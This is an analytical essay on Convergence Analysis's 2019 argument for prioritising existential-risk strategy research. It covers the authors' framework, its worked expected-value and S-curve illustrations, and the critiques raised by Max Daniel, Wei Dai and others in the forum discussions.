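# Convergence Analysis's 2019 case for existential-risk strategy research

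## How the post separates strategy from tactics and implementation

*A case for strategy research* is an essay on how people who want to reduce existential risk should divide their research effort. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson published the essay on 20 June 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and also posted it on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. They wrote it for members of that movement, who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

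Siebe Rozendal wrote the essay as a temporary research assistant for Convergence Analysis, Justin Shovelain supplied many of the ideas, and David Kristoffersson did much of the editing. Convergence began as a collaboration between Kristoffersson and Shovelain on existential risk strategy. It kept that form from 2017 to 2021 and later grew into a larger institute. The essay also explained why the two had founded Convergence.

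The post builds on a passage from "Crunch time", the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI that far outperforms humans. Bostrom argues that strategic analysis has unusually high expected value for people who are perplexed about their situation, because it helps them aim whatever they do next. They need it most when they are uncertain about central matters rather than details. "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign", he writes, meaning that nobody knows whether increasing them would help or hurt. Faster economic growth could be an example, since it might steady societies and make catastrophe less likely, or it might bring dangerous technologies sooner.

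Bostrom had AI in mind. Rozendal and colleagues extend his point to existential risks in general, and think other parts of effective altruism need strategy research too. They state this as a belief and hardly argue for it. Bostrom's passage is also his own judgement, so it is more a starting point for the essay than support for it.

### From a goal to an action

The scheme is a shorter version of the one in Remmelt's *The Values-to-Actions Decision Chain* (2018), which follows an imaginary ethics professor through twelve levels, from meta-ethics through a choice of cause, a new charity and a TED talk to the vibration of the professor's vocal cords. Remmelt thought that effective altruists concentrated at the two ends of the chain, debating priorities or getting things done, and neglected the middle, where somebody has to pick a problem, an intervention and a project. Rozendal and colleagues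 reduce the chain to three levels of research with implementation underneath, and call the result a spine. They order the levels by how directly the research informs action.

At the top level, researchers ask what we should value. The authors call this values research, which they treat as roughly the same as ethics, and its output is a high-level goal. In the essay's main example, the values are longtermist, meaning they give great weight to the far future, and the goal is to minimise existential risk. Other values yield other goals. People who care about the humans and animals alive today might try to minimise the total suffering of farm animals, although the authors admit in a footnote that this leaves out every other animal. People with different values can also share a goal. For example, many causes would gain from an effective altruism movement full of capable people, whatever its members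 believe about ethics.

Strategy research starts from the goal and looks for the best way to reach it, producing a strategic plan that contains a set of strategic goals. The authors suggest that strategy researchers could work out how to divide resources among existential risks, given how large each risk is and how soon it might arrive. One strategic goal might be to reduce the competition over human-level AI.

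Tactics research takes a strategic goal of that kind as given and asks how to carry it out. The essay's example of a tactical question is how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. A diplomat or a foundation could act on a good answer, but it would be of little use to anyone working on pandemics. Rozendal and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which answers to less direct questions are relevant more widely but offer fewer specific recommendations. They add that they don't mean "low-level" as a criticism of the work's quality or importance.

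Implementation means acting on the plan. The authors don't describe this step for their US-China example, but their general remarks suggest what it could include. Someone could try to change the minds of US and Chinese officials, build a group able to study relations between the two countries, or commission further research, which the authors also count as implementation. They concede that the term covers many different actions.

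Someone who starts with the tactical question of how to build trust between Washington and Beijing has already assumed that competition makes human-level AI more dangerous, that governments rather than companies set the pace, and that trust between these two governments would help more than some other measure requiring the same resources. The post uses this subgoal as an illustration and does not defend it. The assumptions may all be true, but checking them is strategy research in the post's sense, and a project that begins with the tactical question may never check them.

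The authors say that people who skip strategy research still have a strategy, but it is implicit. Their example of a naive implicit model is "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". They think such models are often wrong in a young field, where nobody has thought about them for long or tested them against feedback, and that acting on them can do harm.

The essay defines strategy research as "High-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal," and the rest of the essay depends on this definition. The authors wanted something simple that matched how people already used the term, and they deliberately left it loose because they consider the concept imprecise. The definition uses "high-level" twice but doesn't specify how high-level a goal must be for research on achieving it to count as strategy rather than tactics.

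### Informing and improvement research

People need knowledge of the world at every level, so the post adds two further classes of research. Informing research studies what the world is like, and the post notes that science has already produced an enormous amount of it. Improvement research makes other research better by finding missed considerations, fixing methods or borrowing useful models from other fields. For example, a study of how far moral philosophers should rely on intuitions would be improvement research for ethics.

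The authors use "strategic clarity" to mean knowing the relevant actors, the available actions, their likely effects and the best plans. Under strategic uncertainty, people do not know which actions are valuable, insignificant or harmful in expectation. The authors illustrate the link between information and strategy with gene writing, the building of DNA to order. Someone who learns of an improved method but has no strategic understanding would not know how it should change what they do. With more strategic clarity, they could tell which important quantities the method affects, what might follow and how best to react.

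The dependence also runs the other way, because a model of how risk levels and timelines should affect spending isn't a plan until someone estimates those levels and timelines.

The authors note in the fourth footnote that a single project often belongs to several classes at once. Work on prudent national AI policies, for example, can inform high-level strategy and also settle tactical questions of policy-making. This raises the question of where strategy research ends. The authors count work on informing or improvement issues as strategy research if it is done for the sake of strategy, and they call this the "broad" definition. A "narrow" definition would include only pure questions of how to construct a strategy.

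The choice between the narrow and broad definitions of strategy research appears in a footnote, but it affects what the essay is recommending. Under the narrow definition, the essay calls for more people to construct and compare plans, while the broad one also includes a good deal of fact-finding, as long as the facts serve a plan. The broad definition is more sensible, since nobody can make a good plan out of concepts alone, but it makes the essay's main claim harder to disagree with and therefore less informative. A funder who reads that strategy research deserves priority still has to work out how much of it should be fact-finding.

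### Neighbouring terms

This kind of work already had several names in 2019, but the authors found that organisations used them differently and seldom defined them.

The terms *cause prioritisation*, *prioritisation research* and *global priorities research* were more or less interchangeable. All three covered choices between cause areas, such as global health against existential risk, and choices within one. Rozendal and colleagues place choices between cause areas close to values research, although in practice the people who make them often leave the deeper ethical questions alone. Choices within a cause area overlap heavily with strategy research. The distinction depends on what counts as one cause area. Rozendal and colleagues treat all of existential risk reduction as a single area, so they count weighing AI against pandemics as strategy. Someone who regards AI and pandemics as separate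 areas would class the same comparison as a choice between cause areas.

*Macrostrategy* was mainly a term of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. Rozendal and colleagues take it to mean the search for crucial considerations about the long-term future. Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if it would radically change the value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as speeding up economic progress. On this reading, macrostrategy is the upper part of strategy research. The institute used the term more loosely, and also filed its paper on the unilateralist's curse under macrostrategy. The curse is that when each member of a group can take a harmful action alone, it happens too often, because the most over-optimistic member decides for everyone. Rozendal and colleagues see this as a strategic consideration that bears on several risks, but doubt that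 it is a crucial one.

The authors treat *AI strategy* as strategy research on existential risk from AI. More tentatively, they equate AI policy with tactics research on AI risk, and AI governance with AI strategy and policy together. They advise against the phrase "AI tactics research" because it sounds military.

Charity evaluation falls mostly outside strategy research, though it relies on strategic views. The post uses the example of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. It classes GiveWell's work on which kinds of programme to prioritise as strategy research for people whose concern is humans alive today, and its assessments of particular charities as tactics research, or research that informs tactics.

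Was another set of terms worth having? Max Daniel, who wrote the most detailed comment on the EA Forum version, said he was usually wary of attempts to establish terminology without a clear demonstration that it was useful. Here he made an exception. Public writing on macrostrategy and global priorities research was vague enough, in his view, that a clearly stated framework might help, whether or not these particular words caught on. That seems fair. The comparison with GiveWell shows the advantage best, since it separates two activities that one organisation carries out under one name. (Sam Clarke later took up the scheme for AI governance.)

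### The four components

The 2019 definition does not specify what strategy researchers do day to day. *Four components of strategy research*, published on 30 January 2020, divides their work into mapping the space, constructing strategies, modelling causality and prioritising between strategies. Michael Aird, a researcher and writer at Convergence whose forum name is MichaelA, wrote it with Shovelain, Rozendal and Kristoffersson.

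Mapping means listing the actions that people could take and the consequences they should consider. If the list starts empty, a researcher can begin with what others already do in the same field or similar ones, then look for options that fall between the known ones, take a known one further, or are unrelated to any of them. For existential risk, the questions include how efforts to reduce it might backfire. The authors ask the reader to imagine planning without having noticed that one could approach national security officials, or that an overdramatic approach could make those officials take later ones less seriously. Listing the ways an existential catastrophe could happen may also create an information hazard, a risk of harm from the discovery or spread of true information, which Rozendal and colleagues had already raised as a problem in 2019.

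In the next step, constructing, MichaelA and colleagues advise against evaluating interventions one by one, because a movement will use several at once and they will affect each other. Their example is biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. A funder could pay for PhDs in the subject, recruit senior researchers to it, or put its experts in touch with policymakers. Together these might achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, and their order matters too. So a researcher should assemble the interventions into ordered packages before estimating what each package would do.

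Estimating is done through causal modelling, using either a diagram in words or a set of numbers. The authors cite a quantitative model from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, of a package of interventions involving alternative foods. The simplest starting point is to look at what similar strategies have done in the past. Prioritising then means ranking the packages by expected value, either by explicit calculation or by a qualitative method with the same logic. The authors think this ranking can matter a great deal because they expect the best strategies to be far better than typical ones.

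The 2019 essay already contained early forms of all four components. Rozendal and colleagues wrote that finding the best plans requires understanding which parts of the world matter for planning, which actions lead to which consequences, how to combine actions into plans and how to rank the plans. The later version names these activities and puts combining actions into plans before studying consequences.

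A commenter called Unordinary Least Squares objected, "This seems fairly intuitive. What is the novelty here?" Aird, speaking for himself and not for Convergence, replied that good models often seem intuitive. He said that intuitions tend to track the truth in a messy way, and that writing them down with labels makes them easier to think with and discuss. He compared the framework to the familiar economic idea that buyers buy more when prices fall and sellers sell more when prices rise. He granted that the model might add nothing if people already recognised every piece and every connection explicitly.

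The comparison with economics makes the framework look somewhat better than it is. Supply and demand became established because economists derived results from it that were far from obvious, as Aird himself said of explicit models in economics. The 2020 post contains no such result, but it does advise building packages before evaluating their parts, which someone who compares interventions one at a time could act on immediately. That is a modest gain, and about as much as one can expect from a checklist. A commenter had raised a similar complaint with Remmelt in 2018, asking what the decision chain added to what effective altruists already called levels of meta.

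Another reader, EdoArad, guessed that modelling causality would be the hard part, and asked whether Convergence had done any such modelling and whether it had looked at the literature on comparable prioritisation research. Aird thought modelling might well be the hardest part, but that mapping was harder than it looked, because people who have mapped part of a space easily believe they have mapped most of it. He credited mapping with some of effective altruism's biggest successes, including its attention to AI safety and to famine after a nuclear war. On the literature, he said the framework was compatible with the methods of groups such as GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but he cited no work on strategy from outside effective altruism.

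### A spine that bends both ways

Rozendal and colleagues call the boundary between strategy and tactics gradual and accept that some questions fall in between. In the 2020 post, tactics research has the same four components as strategy research on a smaller scale, because every strategy consists of interventions and every intervention consists of smaller steps. For example, a tactician who wants to recruit AI safety researchers maps the possible steps, such as email or a meeting in person. The tactician then combines steps into an intervention, perhaps by having an established researcher talk to machine learning PhD students, and models and ranks the alternatives. If the activities are the same at both levels, strategy and tactics differ only in scale. The distinction is still useful, as many distinctions of degree are, and the US-China example shows that it is often obvious which of two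 questions is more strategic.

Daniel's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns the direction in which information travels. In the essay, each level processes its inputs and produces outputs for the more direct level below. Daniel thought the ideal was a constant back-and-forth between levels. The essay mentions only late and in passing that later insights may raise new questions higher up, and that a little tactics research may clear up some strategic uncertainty. He considered these points very important and would have given them more prominence. He was "quite pessimistic" about strategy research that isn't informed in some way by tactics research, and he tied this view to wider doubts about the tractability of strategy research, meaning how much progress further work would make.

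The US-China example supports him. People who try to set up talks between the two governments may learn that officials will discuss accidents but not limits on capability, or that the companies matter more than the ministries. Either discovery would bear on whether reducing competition belongs in the plan, and a researcher who worked only on strategy might never make it.

Both authors who replied conceded part of the criticism. Kristoffersson agreed that the spine "glosses over a lot of the important dynamics". He thought useful strategy research needed some tactics and data, but that a smaller amount of both would be enough to ground valuable work, and that choosing which to look at was itself a strategic question. Rozendal said they had drawn the spine as a one-way process for clarity, and that the real process was very iterative. He believed the two sides were closer than they seemed,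 but suspected that they still disagreed.

Remmelt's 2018 post, the model for the spine, already had a section on integrating low-level findings into high-level decisions. Remmelt warned of "ideological rust", in which the people who set priorities stop receiving information from below, or stop responding to it, until their models no longer match reality. Remmelt also considered a second name for the chain that described it from the bottom up. Rozendal and colleagues emphasized the top-down half of this picture. By January 2020 the emphasis had shifted, and MichaelA and colleagues wrote of feedback loops and of jumping back and forth between strategy and tactics.

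Daniel also questioned whether "research" is the right word in the definition. He expected reducing strategic uncertainty to look more like executives debating their company's strategy in a meeting than like Newton working out his mechanics. Rozendal replied that good company strategies draw on a lot of research by employees and consultants, and that the meetings raise questions that need more research. He added that companies can check their strategy against profit, while organisations working on existential risk have no such feedback signal. Kristoffersson pointed out that the idea of existential risk reduction itself came from something he would call research. Both replies are reasonable, but Rozendal's point about profit also supports Daniel's view, because strategists who get little feedback have more reason to stay close to the people who are trying things out.

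Convergence Analysis accepts that information moves in both directions between the levels, so the order of the levels doesn't determine which work should come first. Strategy sits above tactics in the diagram, but a tactical project may be the quickest way to find out that a strategic assumption is false. To show that the next researcher or grant should go to strategy, Convergence Analysis needs a further argument about the value of additional work at each level.

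## Why the authors put strategy research first

Rozendal and colleagues don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. People who want to reduce existential risk know roughly what they want, and more work on values is unlikely to change that goal much.
2. They lack strategic clarity about how to reach it.
3. Researchers can find information that would change the plans, at a reasonable cost.
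4. Acting before anyone has that information can do lasting harm.
5. Strategy research is less likely to do harm directly.

If all five hold, the next researcher or grant should usually go to strategy.

The authors write least about the goal. They think strategy research is most valuable after a community has settled what it wants and before it knows how to get it, and that existential risk reduction is at that stage. In a footnote, they mention a different goal for longtermists, Nick Beckstead's "make path-dependent aspects of the far future go as well as possible", which would also cover lasting changes unrelated to catastrophe. Most of the intended readers already wanted to reduce existential risk, so they could easily accept it as the goal.

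### A test for strategic clarity

To show that the field lacks strategic clarity, the authors list six things that people with such clarity would know. They would know the actors, the actions, the likely effects of those actions, which plans are good, how to rank those plans, and that they had missed no important consideration. The authors judge that people working on existential risk had only a basic understanding of all six. Others seem to share this view, and the authors cite Bostrom and a post by Carrick Flynn, who worked on AI policy.

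Few people would dispute that the existential-risk field lacks strategic clarity, but the test is so strict that every field fails it, because nobody can be sure of having missed nothing important. A LessWrong commenter asked whether Convergence had found any domain that did have strategic clarity, and got no answer. A field can also fall well short of clarity and still contain a few actions that are plainly worth taking.

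The authors cite past successes as evidence that there is useful information to find. Earlier thinkers realised that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, and both discoveries had a large effect on what the community worked on. The authors also list open questions whose answers would shift priorities: how much each possible cause contributes to existential risk, when AI capabilities might take off, and how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse.

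The two discoveries show how valuable a crucial consideration can be, but they are poor evidence about the odds of finding another, because nobody has counted the searches that found nothing. A question can also matter enormously even if nobody can answer it. The authors accept that strategy research would be worthless if it were completely intractable. They believe some people can succeed at it, but that it is hard to predict which attempts will succeed.

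### The risk of acting first

The paper's main example of harm is approaching policymakers. Someone who wants to know how receptive officials are to existential risk has to deal with them, and will learn things that no outsider could. But approaching the wrong officials, or approaching the right ones clumsily, can make a government less likely to take the subject seriously. The value of what one learns has to outweigh the expected damage.

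Convergence Analysis argues that strategy research is safer because its recommendations are general and therefore less likely to be wrong. There are also more steps between a recommendation and any action, which leaves more chances to catch a mistake. Strategy researchers can also correct themselves, since part of their job is to ask whether strategy research should continue.

This argument is only half convincing. General advice is less likely to be wrong partly because it commits to less, and a strategic mistake affects more projects than a tactical one. If strategists wrongly conclude that pandemics hardly matter, every project on pandemics suffers. The authors warn that, apart from information hazards, bad strategy research can confuse important actors and make good research harder to find. Researchers who overstate the uncertainty may also lead careful people to hold back while careless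 ones go ahead. The authors expect a number of projects to waste money and talent, and they ask for further research on whether their claim about harm is true.

### What a study has to achieve

An example with invented numbers, which does not come from the post, shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a programme will turn out to be worth either +10 or −8, with equal chances. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. A funder could instead pay 1 for a study that reveals the sign with probability p. If the study succeeds, the funder runs the programme only when it is good, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If the study fails, the funder knows no more than before and runs the programme anyway, for an expected 1. Studying first is therefore worth

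5p + (1 − p) − 1 = 4p

and it beats acting now if p exceeds 0.25.

The result depends heavily on the possible loss. If the bad outcome is −1 instead of −8, acting now is worth 4.5, while even a study that is certain to succeed yields only 5 − 1 = 4. Justifying the study requires a real chance that the programme will do serious harm; uncertainty about how much good it will do isn't enough. This is why Bostrom's remark about not knowing the sign of key parameters matters so much to the argument.

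With the −8 restored, whether to fund the study depends on p, its chance of success, which is also what the dispute over tractability is about. Someone who puts p at 50% should fund the study and someone who puts it at 10% should not, even if they agree completely about how uncertain the field is and how much damage a mistake could do.

### Is the work neglected?

The authors conclude that strategy research is "important and neglected". Effective altruists call a problem neglected when few resources go to it, so an extra researcher or dollar is likely to achieve more there than in a crowded field. To show that strategy research was neglected in 2019, one would want to compare its cost and number of researchers with those of tactics research and implementation. The authors count neither researchers nor money. They infer the need for more strategy research from the field's immaturity, and say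 they believe it has room for more organisations.

In the LessWrong comments, Rozendal wrote that too few people and too little funding went to public strategy research, again without figures. He also hoped to learn how much explicit strategy research was being done privately. The answer could change the case considerably, because if private groups had already made the easier discoveries, a new public group might spend its first years repeating them.

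Kristoffersson made a similar leap in a later discussion of AI risk. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by longtermists. Kristoffersson replied that the remaining 10% justified many more resources, and that perhaps more of them should go to strategy-oriented research rather than technical AI safety. A 10% risk is a strong reason to spend more, but not a reason to prioritise strategy research over other work.

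### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues base their appeal to the field's immaturity on a model of how research produces value. People already work on values, strategy, tactics and implementation, and their skills don't transfer easily. The authors therefore ask where a little more effort would do the most good, rather than expecting a community to finish each level before starting the next. They propose that the cumulative value of research at each level follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

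Researchers face two obstacles in the early phase. If they are unsure of their values, they are likely to pick strategic questions that turn out not to matter, and only values research can help with that. The problems are also vague and entangled, with no agreed way to approach them. Researchers have to structure the field, find its central questions and clarify its concepts, which the authors call disentanglement. They can't do this through moral philosophy, so progress is slow at first.

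The middle phase begins as these obstacles weaken. Answers from the level above rule out irrelevant questions, a larger share of projects produce something useful, and each success raises several new questions. The authors describe this as a period of exponential growth.

By the late phase, researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that is not yet available, or belong to a lower level. Meanwhile, the level below has passed its own early phase, and extra effort does more good there. The authors summarize the model as a heuristic: "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". They believed strategy was that level for existential risk in 2019.

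They describe the curve in words. The logistic function is a standard curve of this shape. If x is the total effort so far and V the value it has produced, then

V(x) = K / (1 + e^(−r(x − m)))

where K is the most the research can ever yield, r sets the steepness and m is the midpoint. The value of a little more effort is the slope of the curve:

V′(x) = rV(1 − V/K)

The slope peaks at rK/4, when the field has produced half of its eventual value. At 10% of the eventual value, the slope is 36% of its peak, and at 1% it is about 4%.

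On the authors' own model, an immature field sits on the slow early part of the curve, where an extra hour of work produces little. Immaturity alone therefore doesn't show that strategy research has a high marginal value. The authors could correctly answer that early work brings the steep part closer, but this helps only if other researchers follow and have enough time to reach it.

It is also hard to tell where on the curve a field is, because the slope is 36% of its peak at both 10% and 90% of the field's eventual value. Someone who sees few results from several years of strategy research could conclude either that researchers are still disentangling the problems or that they have already found most of what they can find.

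A plan may also be very sensitive to when AI capabilities take off, even though nobody may be able to find that out. To be useful, the heuristic has to mean sensitivity to information that researchers can get with reasonable effort, so p matters again.

Convergence Analysis doesn't want every resource to go to one level. Moral philosophers may do best to stay in their field, since they have specialised in it. Some money should go to tactics research and even to implementation, because a quick tactical insight may serve many different plans, and an existing group can respond faster to a new strategic insight.

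They also use the model to answer the common complaint that effective altruists think and talk too much and do too little. They say the community is moving at about the right speed and will act more as it gains clarity. That answer could excuse almost any delay unless someone says beforehand how much clarity is enough. The six-part test can't set that threshold, because no field could pass it.

### Daniel's doubts

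The authors' account of the late phase closely resembles Max Daniel's view of the field in 2019. Daniel was in the first cohort of the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme and later helped run it. He agreed in an EA Forum comment that people faced substantial strategic uncertainty, but he doubted that more strategy research would reduce it much. The institute and others had already invested in such work, and if its marginal value were high, he would have expected to be able to name more specific, valuable results from the previous five years.

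He thought effective altruists had mostly exhausted the strategy research on existential risk that people can usefully do without tactics or data. He credited this kind of research with some insights, such as that humanity's own activities pose a much greater existential risk than nature does. He believed that many more crucial considerations existed but doubted that anyone could find them this way. In the terms of the worked example, he accepted the +10 and the −8 and thought p was low. He admitted that he was mostly stating his view rather than arguing for it, and that people he respected disagreed.

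Daniel was especially pessimistic about outside researchers considering, in the abstract, how to divide resources among existential risks, the example that the post uses to explain what strategy research is. Two of the post's three authors, Kristoffersson and Rozendal, were not equally confident in this example. Kristoffersson agreed that working on it could easily be a bad use of those researchers' time and put more hope in narrower sub-questions. Rozendal replied that this question was almost exactly his next project, as a summer intern at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and that he hoped the results would convince Daniel.

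Rozendal added that much work remained on questions that don't suit academic papers, such as which actions and institutions are needed to reduce existential risk. This is a better reply, because a shortage of academic papers is weak evidence about questions that academics have little reason to study. Daniel had also asked for examples of valuable past strategy research, and Kristoffersson agreed that they would help the argument. On LessWrong, Rozendal named two works he considered good: the paper on the unilateralist's curse and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent. Both came from the Future of Humanity Institute, so the institute had produced some strategy research that he valued, though two examples are few.

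Daniel preferred what he called "easy wins" in informing research. He suggested better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, a list of capability milestones for forecasters, interviews with US officials about their understanding of AI, and a readable summary of theories about why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. He thought he could list 10 to 100 such projects and would pay significant amounts for answers he could trust. When Rozendal noticed that nearly all the examples were about AI, Daniel said he had been thinking about AI most recently and strongly suspected that other areas had easy wins too.

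Many of these projects could count as strategy research under the paper's broad definition, so part of the disagreement is about labels. The rest affects hiring, because Daniel wanted people with expertise in an existing field or an entrepreneur's initiative, and those are different qualifications from being good at exploring the big picture. He also compared useful strategy work to executives debating in a meeting. If he is right, funders would gain more from giving decision-makers time and good briefings than from founding another research group.

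He also thought the authors overstated the danger of interacting with the environment. Someone can learn how a government works by studying past cases, interviewing staff or taking a job there, without recommending anything. Rozendal conceded that they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting". In a footnote to the post, the authors had already made a related point, advising that AI policy focus on the near and medium term, where people could still learn something with less risk of long-term harm.

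The concession gives the funder in the worked example a third option, which is to run a tenth of the programme first as a pilot. Suppose the pilot reveals the sign with probability r. The pilot itself is worth 0.1 on average, and the remaining nine tenths are worth 4.5 if the funder has learned the sign and 0.9 if not. The total is 0.1 + 4.5r + 0.9(1 − r) = 1 + 3.6r, compared with 4p for the study, so a pilot that is as informative as the study is always worth more. The paper's case is strongest where harm does not shrink with scale, for example where one bad meeting with a minister may do as much damage as ten.

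In the thread under Rozendal and colleagues' post, Daniel said that he and Kristoffersson were making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson welcomed the challenge and hoped to deliver "sooner rather than later", but added that foundational research may need time. This caveat is reasonable and fits the S-curve, but it also makes the challenge harder for Convergence to lose, since both sides would expect slow early years.

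### Can anyone predict well enough?

A commenter on LessWrong also questioned the value of strategy research, arguing that people cannot predict events in most of the domains where existential risk is a concern. The reply was that strategy research is how people would get better at predicting. This assumes part of what is in dispute, since a sceptic who thinks p is low because people predict poorly will also doubt that research can help them improve.

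The kind of result the authors cite offers a better answer. The realisation that AI might be an existential risk required no forecast of when or how, yet it redirected a great deal of work. The objection is much stronger against questions such as the timing of an AI takeoff. Poor prediction is also a problem for people who act. In another exchange under Rozendal and colleagues' post, one commenter argued that significant changes to a complex system are probably harmful unless there is reason to think otherwise. Another replied that the same ignorance applies to doing nothing. The response was that decision-makers need a model that is "at least somewhat predictive", which is close to what the authors want strategy researchers to build.

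### Three conditions

The authors name three further considerations that could change the strength of their case, and leave the evidence on them to later work.

Strategy research takes time to become useful, so the more likely a dangerous event is to come soon, the stronger the case for acting on current best guesses. The authors were very unsure about timelines. They were reluctant to act as if timelines were short, because typical short-term measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often seemed to them to bring long-term disadvantages or harm. They also expected slower strategies to be very valuable, even after discounting for the chance that time runs out. In the worked example, a study with p = 0.5 is worth 3 before subtracting the 1 spent on it. If there is a chance t that the result comes too late to use, studying is worth 3(1 − t) − 1, and acting now is better once t is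 above one third.

Kristoffersson's time horizon has shortened since then. In a short 2020 piece, he used a deliberately conservative time frame of 50 years. He later said he might personally have used 20 to 30 years at that time, and 10 years in 2025. Ten years is ample time for a one-year study but not for foundational research that needs a decade to mature.

Research must also influence decisions. The authors allow that there may already be enough actionable knowledge, but too few people able and willing to use it. In that case, resources would do more good if spent on lobbying or on increasing the influence of people likely to decide well. The authors find this hard to assess, and note that influence may take decades to build, which is a reason to start early, but that some strategy research is also slow. If a study has an even chance of finding the sign and decision-makers have an even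 chance of heeding it, its value in the worked example falls to 4 × 0.25 = 1, no better than acting at once.

Finally, others may take actions that are hard to reverse. A government might adopt a premature national AI policy that rules out better strategies. If nobody can persuade it to wait, the authors think it may be right to step in and limit the damage, even if everyone would have been better off had no one acted early. They believed some actions of this kind were already under way, but that only some actors would find good opportunities to respond. Those actors could miss their chance by waiting. For example, an adviser who has a month to comment on a draft AI law can't wait until someone has worked out how AI compares with pandemics.

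## What the authors recommended, and the dispute over publishing

Rozendal and colleagues mainly recommend expanding the field of existential risk strategy, and give separate advice to researchers, research organisations, donors and individual effective altruists.

The authors ask existing researchers to consider how their topic fits into the larger picture, and to share strategic ideas in write-ups and blog posts unless sharing would create an information hazard. They believe most researchers have implicit models that would fall short of academic standards. Once someone writes such a model down, others can improve it, and donors and aspiring researchers can see what the field considers crucial.

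The post recommended that research organisations encourage their staff to try strategy research and to publish even provisional ideas. It doesn't explain why staff would need encouragement, but a later exchange on LessWrong suggests a reason. Wei Dai had been posting strategic ideas there and got little response from professional strategists. Kristoffersson guessed that this was largely due to incentives and habit. The strategists didn't regard LessWrong as their main peer group, and those at the Future of Humanity Institute or the AI company OpenAI could already get quick feedback from colleagues.

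Formal publication also takes a lot of time. Issa Rice, who turned a blog post about AI alignment into a paper, logged 89 hours on the conversion and guessed that writing the original had taken less than 20. Rice's co-author still thinks researchers publish formally too seldom. Davidmanheim, in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, argues that authors undervalue publication because most of the benefit goes to other people, and that reviewers would quickly show that some forum work repeats research its authors didn't know about. Both points apply to strategy research. Blog posts are a quick way to make implicit models public, but their readers have to do the checking that reviewers would have done.

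The authors advise individual effective altruists to test whether they are suited to strategy research, either by interning at a strategy organisation or by writing and sharing a simple model of a strategic question. People with operations skills could support existing groups or start a new one.

### Hits-based giving

The authors recommended that donors look for new strategy organisations to fund, and for ways to pay existing organisations to do more strategy research. Convergence was itself a strategy organisation. Because the field was new and had few established researchers, the authors also recommended hits-based giving, in which a donor accepts that many grants will fail for the sake of a few large successes.

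Suppose a donor makes ten grants costing 1 unit each. Nine achieve nothing and the tenth does 30 units of good. The donor still comes out 20 ahead, because each failed grant loses only its own cost. If each failure also did 3 units of damage, the total would be 30 − 10 − 27 = −7.

The authors expect funding strategy research to become less risky as funders learn and the field matures. But they write that the value of a strategy project is hard to judge even after it has finished, because its consequences are hard to trace. Donors may therefore learn slowly, since they may never find out which grants succeeded, whereas investors in start-ups eventually find out which companies made money. The authors suggest evaluating research organisations, which would help, although evaluators would also have trouble tracing consequences.

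### Dafoe's advice

In a footnote, the authors quote Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who took a different approach. Dafoe agreed that some problems matter more than others, but thought people were too uncertain about which core problems were precise and self-contained enough to work on. He therefore advised people interested in the area to "get a feel for the research landscape" instead of looking for the most neglected problem with the most leverage.

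Wei Dai couldn't see how Dafoe's advice differed from the post's. Rozendal read Dafoe as saying that researchers should start looking for anything of value before they try to structure the whole space. On this reading, they would soon learn whether they were good at finding useful information, and if plenty of it was easy to find, starting quickly would matter more than starting in the right place. Rozendal also guessed that Dafoe might think few people were good at strategy research and want to give advice that suited more people.

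The assumption that there are plenty of easy discoveries to make fits poorly with the post's own S-curve, on which early progress is slow because the problems are still tangled. If Dafoe did hold that view, he and the authors disagreed about how much a newcomer can find without first structuring the field. But the footnote quotes him on uncertainty about the core problems, which the authors also saw, and not on easy discoveries. Some of the remaining difference comes from the audience. Dafoe was advising people who wanted to enter the area, while the post's advice on the big picture is for people already in it, so a newcomer could follow Dafoe's advice for a year and then follow the post's.

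### How strategy research could do harm

The authors argue that research is less likely than action to do harm directly, but concede that strategy research could still do damage in three ways.

The first is through information hazards. Someone who maps the possible existential risks may discover a new one, and publishing it could inspire malicious or careless people. Publishing a plan can also be hazardous, because people with conflicting goals can frustrate it once they know about it. The authors generally advise against pointing out such conflicts in public, unless the other party definitely already knows about both the planners and the plan.

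Bad or badly communicated research can also cause strategic confusion. Research organisations that follow the advice to publish provisional ideas will put more weak ones into circulation, and so risk adding to that confusion. The authors don't discuss this trade-off.

Finally, strategy research can waste resources that might have achieved more elsewhere. For a donor, this is the most manageable of the three harms, because the loss can't exceed what the project used. The damage from a dangerous idea or a confused government can far exceed the grant that led to it.

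### Public or private

Wei Dai had recently heard that people at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI were doing a "fair bit" of work on AI strategy, policy and governance privately, for instance in shared Google documents. Judging by the post's acknowledgements, its authors weren't part of those discussions, and neither was Wei Dai. Outsiders could try to join the private discussions, press for them to become more public, or start a parallel public discussion.

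Wei Dai leaned towards a parallel public discussion, provided that resources and information hazards weren't a problem. Different settings produce different biases, so having several makes it less likely that everyone misses the same thing. Bitcoin and updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, both came out of informal online discussion rather than universities, companies or government institutes. These examples show that public forums can produce original ideas, but neither is existential risk strategy, and neither helps settle whether discussing such strategy in public would be hazardous.

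Rozendal agreed with Wei Dai's preference and confirmed that the authors were not well connected to the private discussions. He thought a few researchers and an engaged audience would be enough to sustain a public field. Such a field would bring in more feedback, give outsiders something to learn from and let people without connections contribute. He considered the information hazards serious but manageable, and thought researchers could send hazardous drafts through an existing draft-sharing network. He believed that more strategy research should be public than private, but warned that he still understood information hazards poorly and might change his mind drastically.

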